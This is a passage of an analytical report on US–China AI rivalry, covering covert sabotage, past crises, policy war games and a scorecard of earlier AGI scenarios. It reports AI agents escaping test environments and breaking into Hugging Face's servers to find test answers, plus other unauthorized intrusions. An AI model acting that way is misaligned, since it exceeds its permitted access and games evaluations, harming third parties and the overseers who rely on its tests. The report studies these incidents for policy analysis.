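Deniability also helps both governments show restraint, even when nobody believes the denial. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the infrastructure hacks at a private meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans took this as a warning about Taiwan. Because the meeting was private, Beijing could make its threat without forcing Washington to respond in public. Trade gives both governments a further reason for restraint. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Washington had shelved sanctions on China's spy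 agency over Salt Typhoon to protect the trade truce. By September 2026, regulators had withdrawn the rules they adopted in response to the hacks, and senators were proposing voluntary security standards for telecoms companies (DiMolfetta 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

Covert conflict can therefore last a long time if it consists of theft and positioning, but it is then hard to distinguish from the covert side of managed rivalry. A contest that includes regular sabotage looks less stable. Israel and Iran fought one for about 15 years, with cyberattacks, explosions and the killing of scientists, before it turned into open war in June 2025. Because both have nuclear weapons, the United States and China would have a stronger reason to avoid open war, and more to lose if they failed.

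### How covert action could escalate by mistake

An intruder who only wants to read a network's files may need the same access as one who wants to wreck it. A victim who discovers the intrusion cannot see its purpose and may assume the worst. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this the cybersecurity dilemma. The problem is worse for AI laboratories, because a spy who could copy a model's weights might also be able to alter them.

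Governments can also blame the wrong attacker. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, someone broke into Pentagon computers, and officials suspected Iraq. The culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. Twenty years later, Russian hackers attacked the Winter Olympics in South Korea and planted clues that pointed to North Korea. The culprit could now also be an AI model that breaks into a foreign network without orders, as an OpenAI model did to the Australian health service in June 2026.

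Officials could also mistake an innocent fault for sabotage, because large training runs often fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of an unexplained slowdown if a rival is sabotaging it and a 10 per cent chance if not. In a calm year, officials think there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is sabotaging the laboratory, and a slowdown raises their estimate to about 16 per cent. In a crisis over Taiwan, they might start at 20 per cent, and the same slowdown would raise their estimate to 69 per cent. Officials are therefore most likely to mistake a fault for sabotage when their governments are already close to fighting.

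Gaining access to infrastructure networks before a conflict adds to this danger. If American officials found the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon in a port's network during a Taiwan crisis, they would have to decide whether China was about to sabotage the port. Removing the hackers could look to Beijing like preparation for war, and Chinese commanders might order the sabotage before they lost access.

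### Sabotage in scenarios and in the record

There is no public evidence that any state has covertly sabotaged a rival's AI training. MIRI found that players in tabletop exercises often do so, and the argument for mutual sabotage deterrence assumes that governments could. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that writers expect sabotage because a country that believes it is in a race to AGI will prioritize both speeding up its own work and slowing its rival's. So far, Washington has publicly tried to slow its rivals mainly through export controls. In August 2026, CNAS advised the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

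Sabotage of training is clearly possible. In 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with its model training and later sued him for about $1.1 million. But the intern had legitimate access, and no one has shown that he was working for a state.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copier gains less from them. This is the nearest thing to an official policy of spoiling a rival's training. A Chinese company that trained on such answers would end up with a worse model and might not know why. This is much milder than breaking into a laboratory, since the copier has to collect the bad data itself. Beijing could still call it sabotage, especially if the altered answers made a model fail in a hospital or a factory.

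The lack of known cases is only modest evidence that sabotage isn't happening. Researchers identified Stuxnet in 2010 and later found that an early version dated from 2007 or before, so a worm that slowed a training run in 2025 could still be undiscovered. Well-executed sabotage would also look like ordinary technical failure. However, Chinese models have stayed within months of the American ones, so any secret campaign against them hasn't achieved much. More likely, neither government has yet been frightened enough by the other's AI to risk sabotage. Scenario writers can reasonably treat theft and positioning as the normal background to US–China relations. Frequent sabotage is a bigger assumption and needs a cause, such as an approaching intelligence explosion.

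### Security, openness and state control

The threat of theft has already made AI companies more closed. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal security after DeepSeek's rise, limiting which employees could see its most sensitive projects. Several companies also show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly because the full text would help competitors train on it. Outside safety researchers also use the full text to look for signs that a model is deceiving people.

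Defences against distillation could interfere with safety testing. The agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, but an independent tester's account may do the same. If a company then gives the tester altered answers, the test results will be wrong. Testers would therefore need agreed access, which would make them more dependent on the company or on a government.

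Physical attacks push companies to seek protection from the state. Data centres have fences and cameras but no air defences, and Goldman reports that insurance is becoming expensive or unavailable. In the CSIS commentary, Emily Harding proposes that Washington treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, share more intelligence with the companies and consider acting as a backup insurer. A guarantee like this might deter a drone strike, but it would also make covert conflict harder to contain, because Washington would have promised to respond forcefully to damage that it might otherwise have left Amazon to deal with.

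A company that works closely with the military is also a more plausible target. The Pentagon reportedly used Claude, running on Amazon's cloud, for intelligence work during the Iran war. RUSI notes that an attacker can lawfully strike a data centre with both civilian and military users under certain conditions, but usually can't tell from outside who is using it. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is now considering underground data centres. These would be safer from drones, but it would be harder for a rival government to see what was inside.

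## How crises move relations: real cases and simulated ones

Washington could shelve its sanctions over Salt Typhoon because the theft of phone records didn't require an immediate response. In a crisis, leaders have to act, and their first few decisions can shape relations for years. Both outcomes that Medeiros thought possible, restraint and lasting hostility, have precedents.

### Four crises compared

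| Crisis | Shock | First reaction | Time to talks | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, October 1962 | Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba | American naval quarantine | Letters at once; settlement in 12 days | Hotline and partial test ban; larger Soviet missile force |
| Pelosi visit, August 2022 | Speaker of the House visits Taiwan | Chinese missile launches; eight dialogues cut | 3 months to a leaders' meeting; 17 to the cancelled military talks | Chinese flights across the middle of the strait become routine |
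| Balloon, February 2023 | Chinese balloon crosses the United States | Blinken cancels his trip to Beijing; US shoots the balloon down | 2 weeks to an angry meeting; 3 months to a constructive one | Little |
| Rare earths and tariffs, October 2025 | New Chinese export controls | Threat of an extra 100% tariff | 3 weeks to a truce | Truce, still in force; both sides work to reduce dependence |

In 1962 President Kennedy's advisers at first leaned towards bombing the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy instead chose a naval quarantine, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, several days to think. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy held back the planned retaliation, and that evening his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. The next day Khrushchev agreed to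 remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a hotline and a nuclear test ban in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but both ideas predated it. The two governments had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958, and the Americans had proposed faster communication between leaders in a disarmament plan six months before the crisis. The fright seems to have helped them agree on existing proposals.

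After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China punished Washington by cutting off regular military talks and discussions about climate and drugs, among other contacts. Biden and Xi had talked by phone five days before the visit, so direct contact between the leaders didn't prevent the crisis. The Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 probably only delayed a thaw that Biden and Xi had begun in Bali in November 2022. Secretary of State Antony Blinken reached Beijing four and a half months late. At a summit in November 2023, the two leaders agreed to restart the military talks and to hold talks on AI, which later took place in Geneva.

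The trade clash of October 2025 was settled faster than any of the other crises except Cuba. Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* reports that Trump had raised tariffs on China to as much as 140 per cent earlier that year, then changed course when China retaliated. On 9 October, after Washington had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, Beijing announced that exporters would need its permission even for foreign goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra tariff the next day. Negotiators met in Malaysia two weeks later, and on 30 October Trump and Xi agreed in Busan, South Korea, to suspend most of the new measures for a year. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that they extended the truce by two months in September 2026.

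The United States and China had less to trade after Pelosi's visit and the balloon's flight, which nobody could undo, than in 2025, when each could revoke its own measures. Khrushchev could also reverse his move in 1962 by shipping his missiles home. After each of the three recent crises, the leaders repaired relations around a summit that both had other reasons to attend, in Bali, San Francisco and South Korea. Some of the recovery that looks like a response to the crisis may therefore reflect only when the next meeting was scheduled.

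Four cases are a very small sample, and not a random one, since all are famous and all ended without war. The crisis of July 1914 isn't among them because it led to a world war. Including a less famous Cold War case would also change the pattern. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, which wrecked a summit in Paris, and the two countries went through crises over Berlin and Cuba before relations improved.

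Four peaceful endings do not show that crises are safe. If each crisis had carried a 10 per cent chance of war, all four would still have ended peacefully 66 per cent of the time. That falls to 24 per cent if the chance of war was 30 per cent.

### Whether AI accidents led to the September agreements

An AI accident and a diplomatic agreement came within weeks of each other in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's servers to look for the test answers. OpenAI and outside researchers later counted nearly 700 agents in the attack.

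Roytburg reports that on 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after another escape.

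Washington and Beijing announced their incident channel three days after the Security Council meeting. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) begins its account of the deal with weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation, which suggests the two are connected, though the dates make the connection less obvious.

| Date in 2026 | AI incidents | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | | Delegations at the Beijing summit discuss AI guardrails |
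| 11 July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, source unknown | |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Reuters reports that AI talks will take place in September |
| 4 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in the spring | Reuters reports a US proposal that laboratories share information on AI-linked attacks |
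| 20 September | An OpenAI model escapes its test environment at about this time | Bessent proposes an incident notification system |
| 26 September | | Both governments confirm the dialogue and the channel |

The break-in can't have caused the talks themselves. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported the Beijing discussions in May, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wrote about the dialogue as already under way two days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, reported on 21 July that the talks would take place in September and described them as a significant outcome of the May summit. If anything, the talks were late, since Bessent had said in May that meetings could start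 within four to eight weeks.

An earlier shock may have mattered more. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted before the Beijing summit that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent had warned banks to prepare for attacks. Analysts quoted by Chen said Mythos was among Beijing's priorities for the talks. That alarm was about the possible misuse of a model, whereas the July break-in was an accident.

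Of everything in the agreement, the break-ins could most plausibly have influenced the incident channel. In May, according to Semafor, Bessent described the talks as a way to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that by September Washington also wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and had suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves". The notification system followed about two weeks later. But the worry behind it was older, since The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, listed unexpected behaviour by AI models among the topics planned before the May summit.

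Bessent has explained the talks in several ways. In May he said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. In September he said the two leading AI powers needed to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). In October he told Axios that the Chinese had not realised how powerful their own open models were until Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He did not mention Hugging Face in any of these remarks. They are also one American official's account of Chinese motives, and it suits him to present Beijing as having learned a lesson.

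The summit may also explain the agreement. Chinese officials regarded the AI talks as a major result for the leaders to announce, so the two sides would probably have signed something even without the break-ins. The break-ins probably helped to focus the agreement on accidents and warnings. An American or Chinese draft from before 16 July that contained a notification system would be evidence against even this limited effect, but neither government has published one.

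Public alarm did not change either government's view of regulation much. In early September, China, the United States and other G20 members signed the Carolina Principles, which discourage rules written specifically for AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would encourage AI, "not rein it in". Prescott, who is sceptical about the summit, thinks the hotline may be no more than an arrangement for Bessent and He Lifeng to pick up their phones in a crisis.

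### Crises staged in Washington

There has been no crisis over AGI itself, so researchers have simulated some. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The group hears what has happened, discusses options from its staff, and recommends a course of action.

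Predd and colleagues ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Participants first had to decide whether to believe either claim. They then argued about what was holding American companies back. Many recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage.

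Participants who believed in that advantage gave more serious consideration to measures that would speed up American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants also disagreed about which danger was greater. Those who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to obstruct China's programme or accelerate America's, while those who worried mainly about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, writes that even experienced policymakers struggled with so much technical and geopolitical uncertainty at once.

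The finding is useful because it identifies a belief that officials could examine before a crisis. But the participants' beliefs weren't randomly assigned. People who already distrusted China may have been readier both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to recommend aggressive measures. If so, changing that belief alone might have less effect than the exercise suggests. The Chinese side also existed only as reports given to the players, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would respond to an aggressive American move or whether an offer of talks would have worked.

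Two other scenarios in the series are closer to accidents than to races. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack. It was published less than nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though the real attack was far smaller. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest of the three sets, with ten runs about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Its 119 participants were senior officials, analysts and subject experts. The three sets total 20 runs, all played from the US side.

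The AI Futures Project's tabletop games do include an opponent who can respond. Different players take the parts of the American and Chinese governments, the companies and the AI systems. The group drew on about 25 of these games for *AI 2027*, but there seems to be no public tally of how many ended in a deal, a war or an AI takeover. MIRI reports that both teams often sabotaged each other, but its account is second-hand. Because the same group wrote the scenario and designed the game, players start from much the same assumptions as the scenario, so a race in the game is weak evidence for the race in *AI 2027*.

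### What pushes relations each way

An open channel helps most when neither side wants to use it as leverage. Bessent and He had held four rounds of talks in 2025, in Geneva, London, Stockholm and Madrid, before the October clash, and they were negotiating again within weeks of it. The military talks were an obvious target for Beijing in 2022, because cancelling them showed anger and did China little harm. Talking also gives leaders a way out of a crisis only if they want one. In 1914 all the channels were open, and the German and Russian emperors, who were cousins, exchanged telegrams until their countries were at war.

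Clear attribution matters most when the truth is less alarming than the suspicion. Nobody doubted who had issued the export controls of October 2025. It was also clear who owned the balloon, but not what it was for, and the Pentagon said only months later that it had not collected intelligence while crossing the country. With AI accidents, both the source and the purpose are harder to establish. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face could tell an AI system was responsible but not which model powered it. That became clear only when OpenAI came forward, ten days after the break-in. OpenAI has since worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check what its models did in both networks.

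If the victim had been a Chinese bank, the Chinese government would have spent those ten days wondering whether the attack was deliberate. The Cuban crisis lasted only slightly longer. The incident channel is meant to shorten such waits. If an attack was deliberate, however, clear attribution does not help keep the peace and may give the victim's government a reason to go to war.

Domestic politics has pushed leaders toward both confrontation and calm. Kennedy faced congressional elections within weeks and could not be seen to bargain away allied missiles, so he kept secret his promise to remove them from Turkey. Biden faced loud demands to shoot down a Chinese balloon that people could see from the ground in Montana. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, both Trump and Xi had reasons to want calm. Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it*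 (2026) described Trump as under pressure from inflation, an unpopular war with Iran and farmers who had lost export markets, and Xi as facing debt, deflation and weak demand abroad.

The same leader can have the opposite incentive after a different shock. Trump signed a trade deal with China in January 2020 but then, according to Brookings, turned against Beijing mainly over the spread of COVID-19 and its effect on his chances of re-election. The pandemic endangered both countries, but each blamed the other for it, and by July 2020 they were closing each other's consulates. An AI accident that spread from one country to the other in an election year could damage relations in the same way, even if the two governments had a hotline.

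The belief that time is short is the condition AI seems most likely to change. In 1914 generals on several sides feared that their enemies would mobilise first. Kennedy's quarantine of Cuba worked partly because it slowed the crisis down while his advisers worried that the missiles would soon be ready to fire. The present truce between the United States and China depends on both governments believing they gain from delay. In *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), a set of essays from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that each side is using the calm to reduce its dependence on the other and build new leverage for the next round. She adds that a détente driven by two leaders could end at either one's whim.

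Two Moonshots gives China 12 months to reach AGI, which removes the reason for patience. Many participants turned to measures that would make a clash more likely. None of the four real crises fully tests that condition, because neither side in 2022, 2023 or 2025 thought it was about to fall permanently behind. In Fearon's terms, those crises imposed costs on both sides without shifting power quickly, which leaves room for a bargain.

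In a RAND model of the AI race, incentives favour acceleration until the two governments can coordinate based on *common knowledge* of the risks, meaning that each understands the danger and knows that the other does too. A public accident can create common knowledge in a way that secret briefings can't, because each government can see that the other has watched it happen. A rival's breakthrough has a different effect, because even if both governments learn of it on the same day, the news means that one is winning and the other is running out of time.

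## Earlier scenarios compared with events from 2022 to 2026

RAND's crisis exercises have no dates, so events can't prove them wrong. Three well-known scenarios contain dated claims about the United States and China, and many of those dates have passed. Their claims were roughly right about how far China would lag in chips and models, but often wrong about what governments would do.

### What the three scenarios claimed

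Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, wrote an imagined history of the following five years, treating each year as settled before starting on the next. Most of it is about chatbots, propaganda and the economy, but China matters at three points. In 2024 China and the United States fight a "full-on chip battle" with export controls and tariffs. That year Beijing is also so pleased with the results of AI-driven persuasion in Xinjiang and Hong Kong that it privately brings forward its timetable for taking Taiwan. By 2026 the internet has split into territories with their own censorship, one of them run by the Chinese Communist Party.

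Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, argues in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that China could catch up by building more data centres than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He thinks China's 7-nanometre chips would be good enough, since Nvidia's A100 was made with the same generation of technology, and notes that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments frightened enough to want one would also realise that being months behind could mean being behind for good, so each would be tempted to break out of it.

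Two other chapters make claims with dates. *Lock Down the Labs* warns that American laboratories will leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to Beijing within 12 to 24 months, and predicts that open-weight models will fall far behind the best closed ones. *IV. The Project* predicts a government-led AGI programme by 2027 or 2028, in which the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

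In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, China starts to take AGI seriously in the middle of 2026, when it has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. Its own chips are about three years behind and its models about six months behind. The Chinese leader starts to nationalise AI research and makes companies share what they know. A guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant begins to receive more than 80 per cent of new chips. Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights but consider waiting for a better model, because they expect to get only one chance.

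### The scorecard

In the table, "not" means that there was no public evidence of the event by early December 2026. The table omits claims that only insiders could confirm, such as Party officials discussing a blockade of Taiwan.

| Claim | Written | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip battle with export controls and tariffs in 2024 | 2021 | Happened, early | Controls on AI chips began in October 2022 |
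| Beijing brings forward its Taiwan timetable in 2024 | 2021 | Not | US intelligence reported no fixed timetable in March 2026 |
| Internet split into territories by 2026, one of them China's | 2021 | Partly | China's part already existed in 2021 |
| China makes enough 7-nanometre chips for giant clusters "in a few years" | 2024 | Not yet due | Huawei's 2026 output is under 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power |
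| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to Beijing by mid-2026 | 2024 | Not | Accusations of distillation, but no confirmed theft of major algorithms |
| Open-weight models fall far behind | 2024 | Not | The best trail by about four months |
| Government-led AGI project by 2027–28 | 2024 | Not yet due | More state control over laboratories, no merger |
| No safety treaty with China | 2024 | Happened so far | Talks and an incident channel, but no limits on AI |
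| An open-weight model matches the leader's late-2025 public model by early 2026 | 2025 | Partly | Estimates of the lag range from four to eight months |
| China has about 12% of AI compute in mid-2026 | 2025 | Partly | About 9% at the end of 2025 |
| Chinese chips about three years behind | 2025 | Happened | Three to four years |
| Chinese models about six months behind | 2025 | Happened | Seven or eight months |
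| China starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | 2025 | Not | Its AI companies still compete with one another |
| Tianwan zone takes over 80% of new Chinese chips | 2025 | Not | No such zone is publicly known |
| Pentagon expands its contracts with the leading laboratory in late 2026 | 2025 | Happened, early | Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 |
| China steals a leading model's weights in February 2027 | 2025 | Not yet due | No confirmed theft |

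Of the 13 claims that have come due, five happened, three partly happened and five didn't. Counting each partial result as half gives 50 per cent. The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own forecasts about AI as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which gives 57 per cent by the same method. The difference is not meaningful with so few claims, because changing a single verdict from "not" to "happened" would raise 50 per cent to 58.

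*AI 2027*'s figure of 12 per cent for China's share of compute may be more accurate than "partly" suggests. Given the uncertainty about smuggling, the share was probably between 7 and 13 per cent at the end of 2025, so 12 per cent is possible but towards the high end. By mid-2026 a share that high was less likely, because Nvidia was adding far more compute than Huawei.

Most of the correct predictions required little foresight. Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, so a writer in April 2025 who expected no change would have predicted that gap as well as *AI 2027* did, and would have been more accurate about nationalisation and the Tianwan zone. Tariffs on Chinese goods were three years old when Kokotajlo predicted a trade fight over chips, but his prediction of sweeping export controls was a real success.

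### Government control of American laboratories

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reviews the AI 2027 scenario a year after its release. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had been the most cautious contributor to the original timeline forecasts. The review finds the scenario's account of relations between Washington and the laboratories uncomfortably accurate. After the Pentagon contract, Anthropic refused some of the government's terms. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally used for firms connected to foreign adversaries, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. A federal judge blocked the designation. OpenAI accepted the terms Anthropic had refused.

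These events resemble the scenarios, but the government used its power for different purposes. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic remove safeguards. In *AI 2027*, the government considers using that law to concentrate AI resources in one project. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, laboratories join forces under the state, whereas the US government punished one laboratory and rewarded its competitor. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 didn't merge any laboratories either. The government has gained power over the companies earlier than in *AI 2027*, but it hasn't used that power to build a national project.

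FutureSearch also places the passage about Pentagon contracts in early 2026. The passage is set in late 2026, so the real contract came more than a year earlier than in the scenario.

### Where other gradings differ

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) is a self-assessment of the *AI 2027* scenario. It estimates that measurable AI progress ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace and that most of the scenario's qualitative claims were on track. It finds the race among American companies closer than predicted, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine. Its only comment on the passage about the arms race with China concerns how much AI helps with coding. The AI Futures Project had listed no grading of the 2026 passages on its blog by late November, so the scenario's writers have not graded its claims about China's awakening.

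*AI 2027 Tracker One Year of Predictions vs Reality* (2026), an outside project, follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it rated 27 of them as confirmed, ahead or on track, and nine as not yet testable. It describes a pattern in which dangers and government involvement arrive before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. This fits Washington's dealings with the laboratories, but the reverse is true of China, where chips and models are about where the scenario put them and the state's predicted response has not happened.

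FutureSearch noticed the same absence and took it as evidence against a major role for China in what follows, which goes too far. The Chinese government has behaved differently from *AI 2027*'s forecast, but China's companies have mattered about as much as the scenario expected, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 three months after FutureSearch's review. A secret programme would also be hard to detect, though moving the country's best researchers to a nuclear power plant would be difficult to hide for long.

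*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is the fullest grading of Aschenbrenner's claims. It rates three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The claim rated wrong is that open-weight models would fade. The scorecard promises to reopen that verdict if those models lag by more than about 18 months for two generations in a row. It also discloses that Claude did much of the research and drafting.

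The table supports that verdict, but its implications are less clear. The scorecard argues that if capable AI spreads within months, locking down the laboratories delays rivals but doesn't deny them the technology, which weakens the case for an arms race. One reader replied that open models are still too far behind to make a race less urgent. The scorecard's argument is stronger at the current pace of progress, because a four-month lead gives little lasting power. But during an intelligence explosion, even four months could be a large lead, and the argument for guarding it would return.

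Aschenbrenner expected a few American laboratories to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. The small gap could mean that he overestimated how much the secrets mattered, or that China had already stolen them. The public record favours the first explanation, because DeepSeek introduced real improvements of its own. Distillation makes the evidence less clear, because Chinese companies may have gained much from American models without stealing algorithms, a possibility his essay didn't allow for.

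In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the dated claims more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He notes that commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security crackdown Aschenbrenner expected.

### What none of them foresaw

None of the three scenarios includes Washington reopening chip sales to China. *AI 2027* comes closest, since China gets some of its compute in that scenario by legally buying older chips. But China is desperate for hardware there, whereas the real Chinese government kept out most of the H200s that Washington had cleared, to protect Huawei's market. A leadership that expected AGI within a year or so would probably have cared more about getting the chips than about protecting Huawei.

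None of the earlier scenarios includes diplomacy through the end of 2026, so they have no equivalent of that year's three Trump–Xi summits or the incident channel. In *AI 2027*, the first US–China summit on AI takes place in 2028. Aschenbrenner's argument against treaties is still sound for agreements that limit AI, the only kind he considered. It doesn't apply to an incident channel, which gives neither side a reason to break out.

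All three also missed Beijing's use of rare earths as a weapon in October 2025 and the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026. Third countries barely appear in them. Aschenbrenner did predict a coalition of democracies, and Pax Silica looks a little like one, but it includes the United Arab Emirates, which isn't a democracy.

Kokotajlo's 2021 story mentions Kamala Harris winning the 2024 election. Trump won, and the reopened chip sales and the three summits were largely his choices. Forecasters could not have predicted the election result or those choices from trends in computing power.

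### Yan Xuetong's managed competition

Yan Xuetong, a scholar of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, starts from diplomacy and reaches a much calmer forecast. *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (Yan, 2026) summarises a book of forecasts for the next decade. He expects intense competition and an arms race in intelligent weapons, but little risk of direct war, because China and the United States will probably have built a mechanism to manage their rivalry. They may also have agreed on rules for cyberspace and AI, negotiating them bilaterally before offering them to other countries, much as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear non-proliferation.

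Yan and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether a close race is more dangerous. Aschenbrenner thinks it is the most dangerous kind, because nobody can risk slowing down for safety. Yan thinks a narrower gap makes war less likely. He argues that equals deter each other better and adopt similar strategies, which makes it easier for each to understand the other, and he points out that the Cold War was more dangerous before the two sides reached a rough balance than after. Both can be right, since a close race might leave laboratories less time for testing while making their governments more careful about fighting. Yan also assumes that power shifts slowly, which in Fearon's model gives little reason for preventive war. A sudden intelligence explosion would make that assumption false. Yan says that AGI could be as catastrophic as a nuclear winter, but he treats the danger as a reason for the two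 governments to agree on rules.

The new forecasts are all for 2035, so none can be judged right yet. Events in the first year fit some of them. The AI talks are bilateral and run by senior officials, as he expected military dialogue to be. Brazil and Russia, which he expects to side with China, both joined Beijing's AI organisation, and India, which he expects to lean towards Washington, joined Pax Silica. He expects France and Germany to stay fairly neutral, but the European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on behalf of the whole EU. He also published his summary in January 2026, when the trade truce was already more than two months old.

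Yan scored his previous forecasts, which ran to 2023, at 82.3 per cent. This is not comparable with the 50 per cent for the AI scenarios, because he judged his own predictions and because it is much easier to predict correctly that a rivalry will continue than that a government will build a guarded research zone next to a particular power plant. Almost every sentence in his new forecasts uses "may", which will make it hard to mark any of them wrong in 2035. His forecasts also favour his own country, for instance by expecting other governments to trust China more than the United States.

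### Limits of the score

Sixteen claims is a small sample, and choosing them after the event required judgement. A different reader might count nationalisation and the Tianwan zone as one miss, or leave out the treaty claim, which has no end date and so stays correct until a treaty is signed. Phrases like "in a few years" and "key breakthroughs" also make claims hard to prove wrong. The two-year scorecard adds that concrete claims are the easiest to grade, so any score gives too much weight to numbers and too little to strategy.

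Scenarios without dates can't be scored for accuracy. RAND's eight futures and MIRI's four are undated, so events since 2022 can only make them seem more or less plausible. A dated forecast that misses by a year therefore looks worse than an undated scenario that might be wrong about everything.

Another problem is that some of the assessments come from the forecasters' collaborators. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario as a basically reasonable history of the following years, while noting that the chip controls came early and that the predicted surge in AI propaganda didn't arrive. Its author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo agreed in a comment at Second Thoughts that AI propaganda had not been as effective as he feared. His claim about Taiwan depended on effective propaganda, because Beijing's new confidence in the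 scenario comes from successful persuasion.

### Whether the errors lean towards confrontation

All five failed claims described a more closed, state-run contest between the two countries than the one that took place. Four overestimated what Beijing would do about AI or Taiwan, and the fifth overestimated how much American companies could keep to themselves. The summits and the incident channel, which the scenarios left out, also point to calmer relations than the scenarios described.

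The scenarios understated hostility in their timing, however. Washington imposed chip controls about two years earlier than in the 2021 scenario, and the Pentagon acted more than a year earlier than predicted. None of the scenarios included the rare-earth clash. So they exaggerated how much hostility would come from AGI, rather than hostility in general. Most of the trouble between 2022 and 2026 came from disputes over Taiwan, a Chinese balloon, tariffs and minerals, with the chip controls as the main exception.

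Supporters of *AI 2027* can argue that Beijing's awakening is merely late. If progress since April 2025 has run at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the real world will reach the scenario's mid-2026 in about March 2027. If Chinese companies are still competing freely by then, delay will be a weaker explanation, though still a possible one. Second Thoughts points out that the 65 per cent figure comes largely from benchmarks and data centre construction. The *AI 2027* team estimated that uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers, was only 17 per cent of what it had predicted. On that measure, Beijing would have had much less to react to.

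## Signs that managed rivalry is turning into conflict

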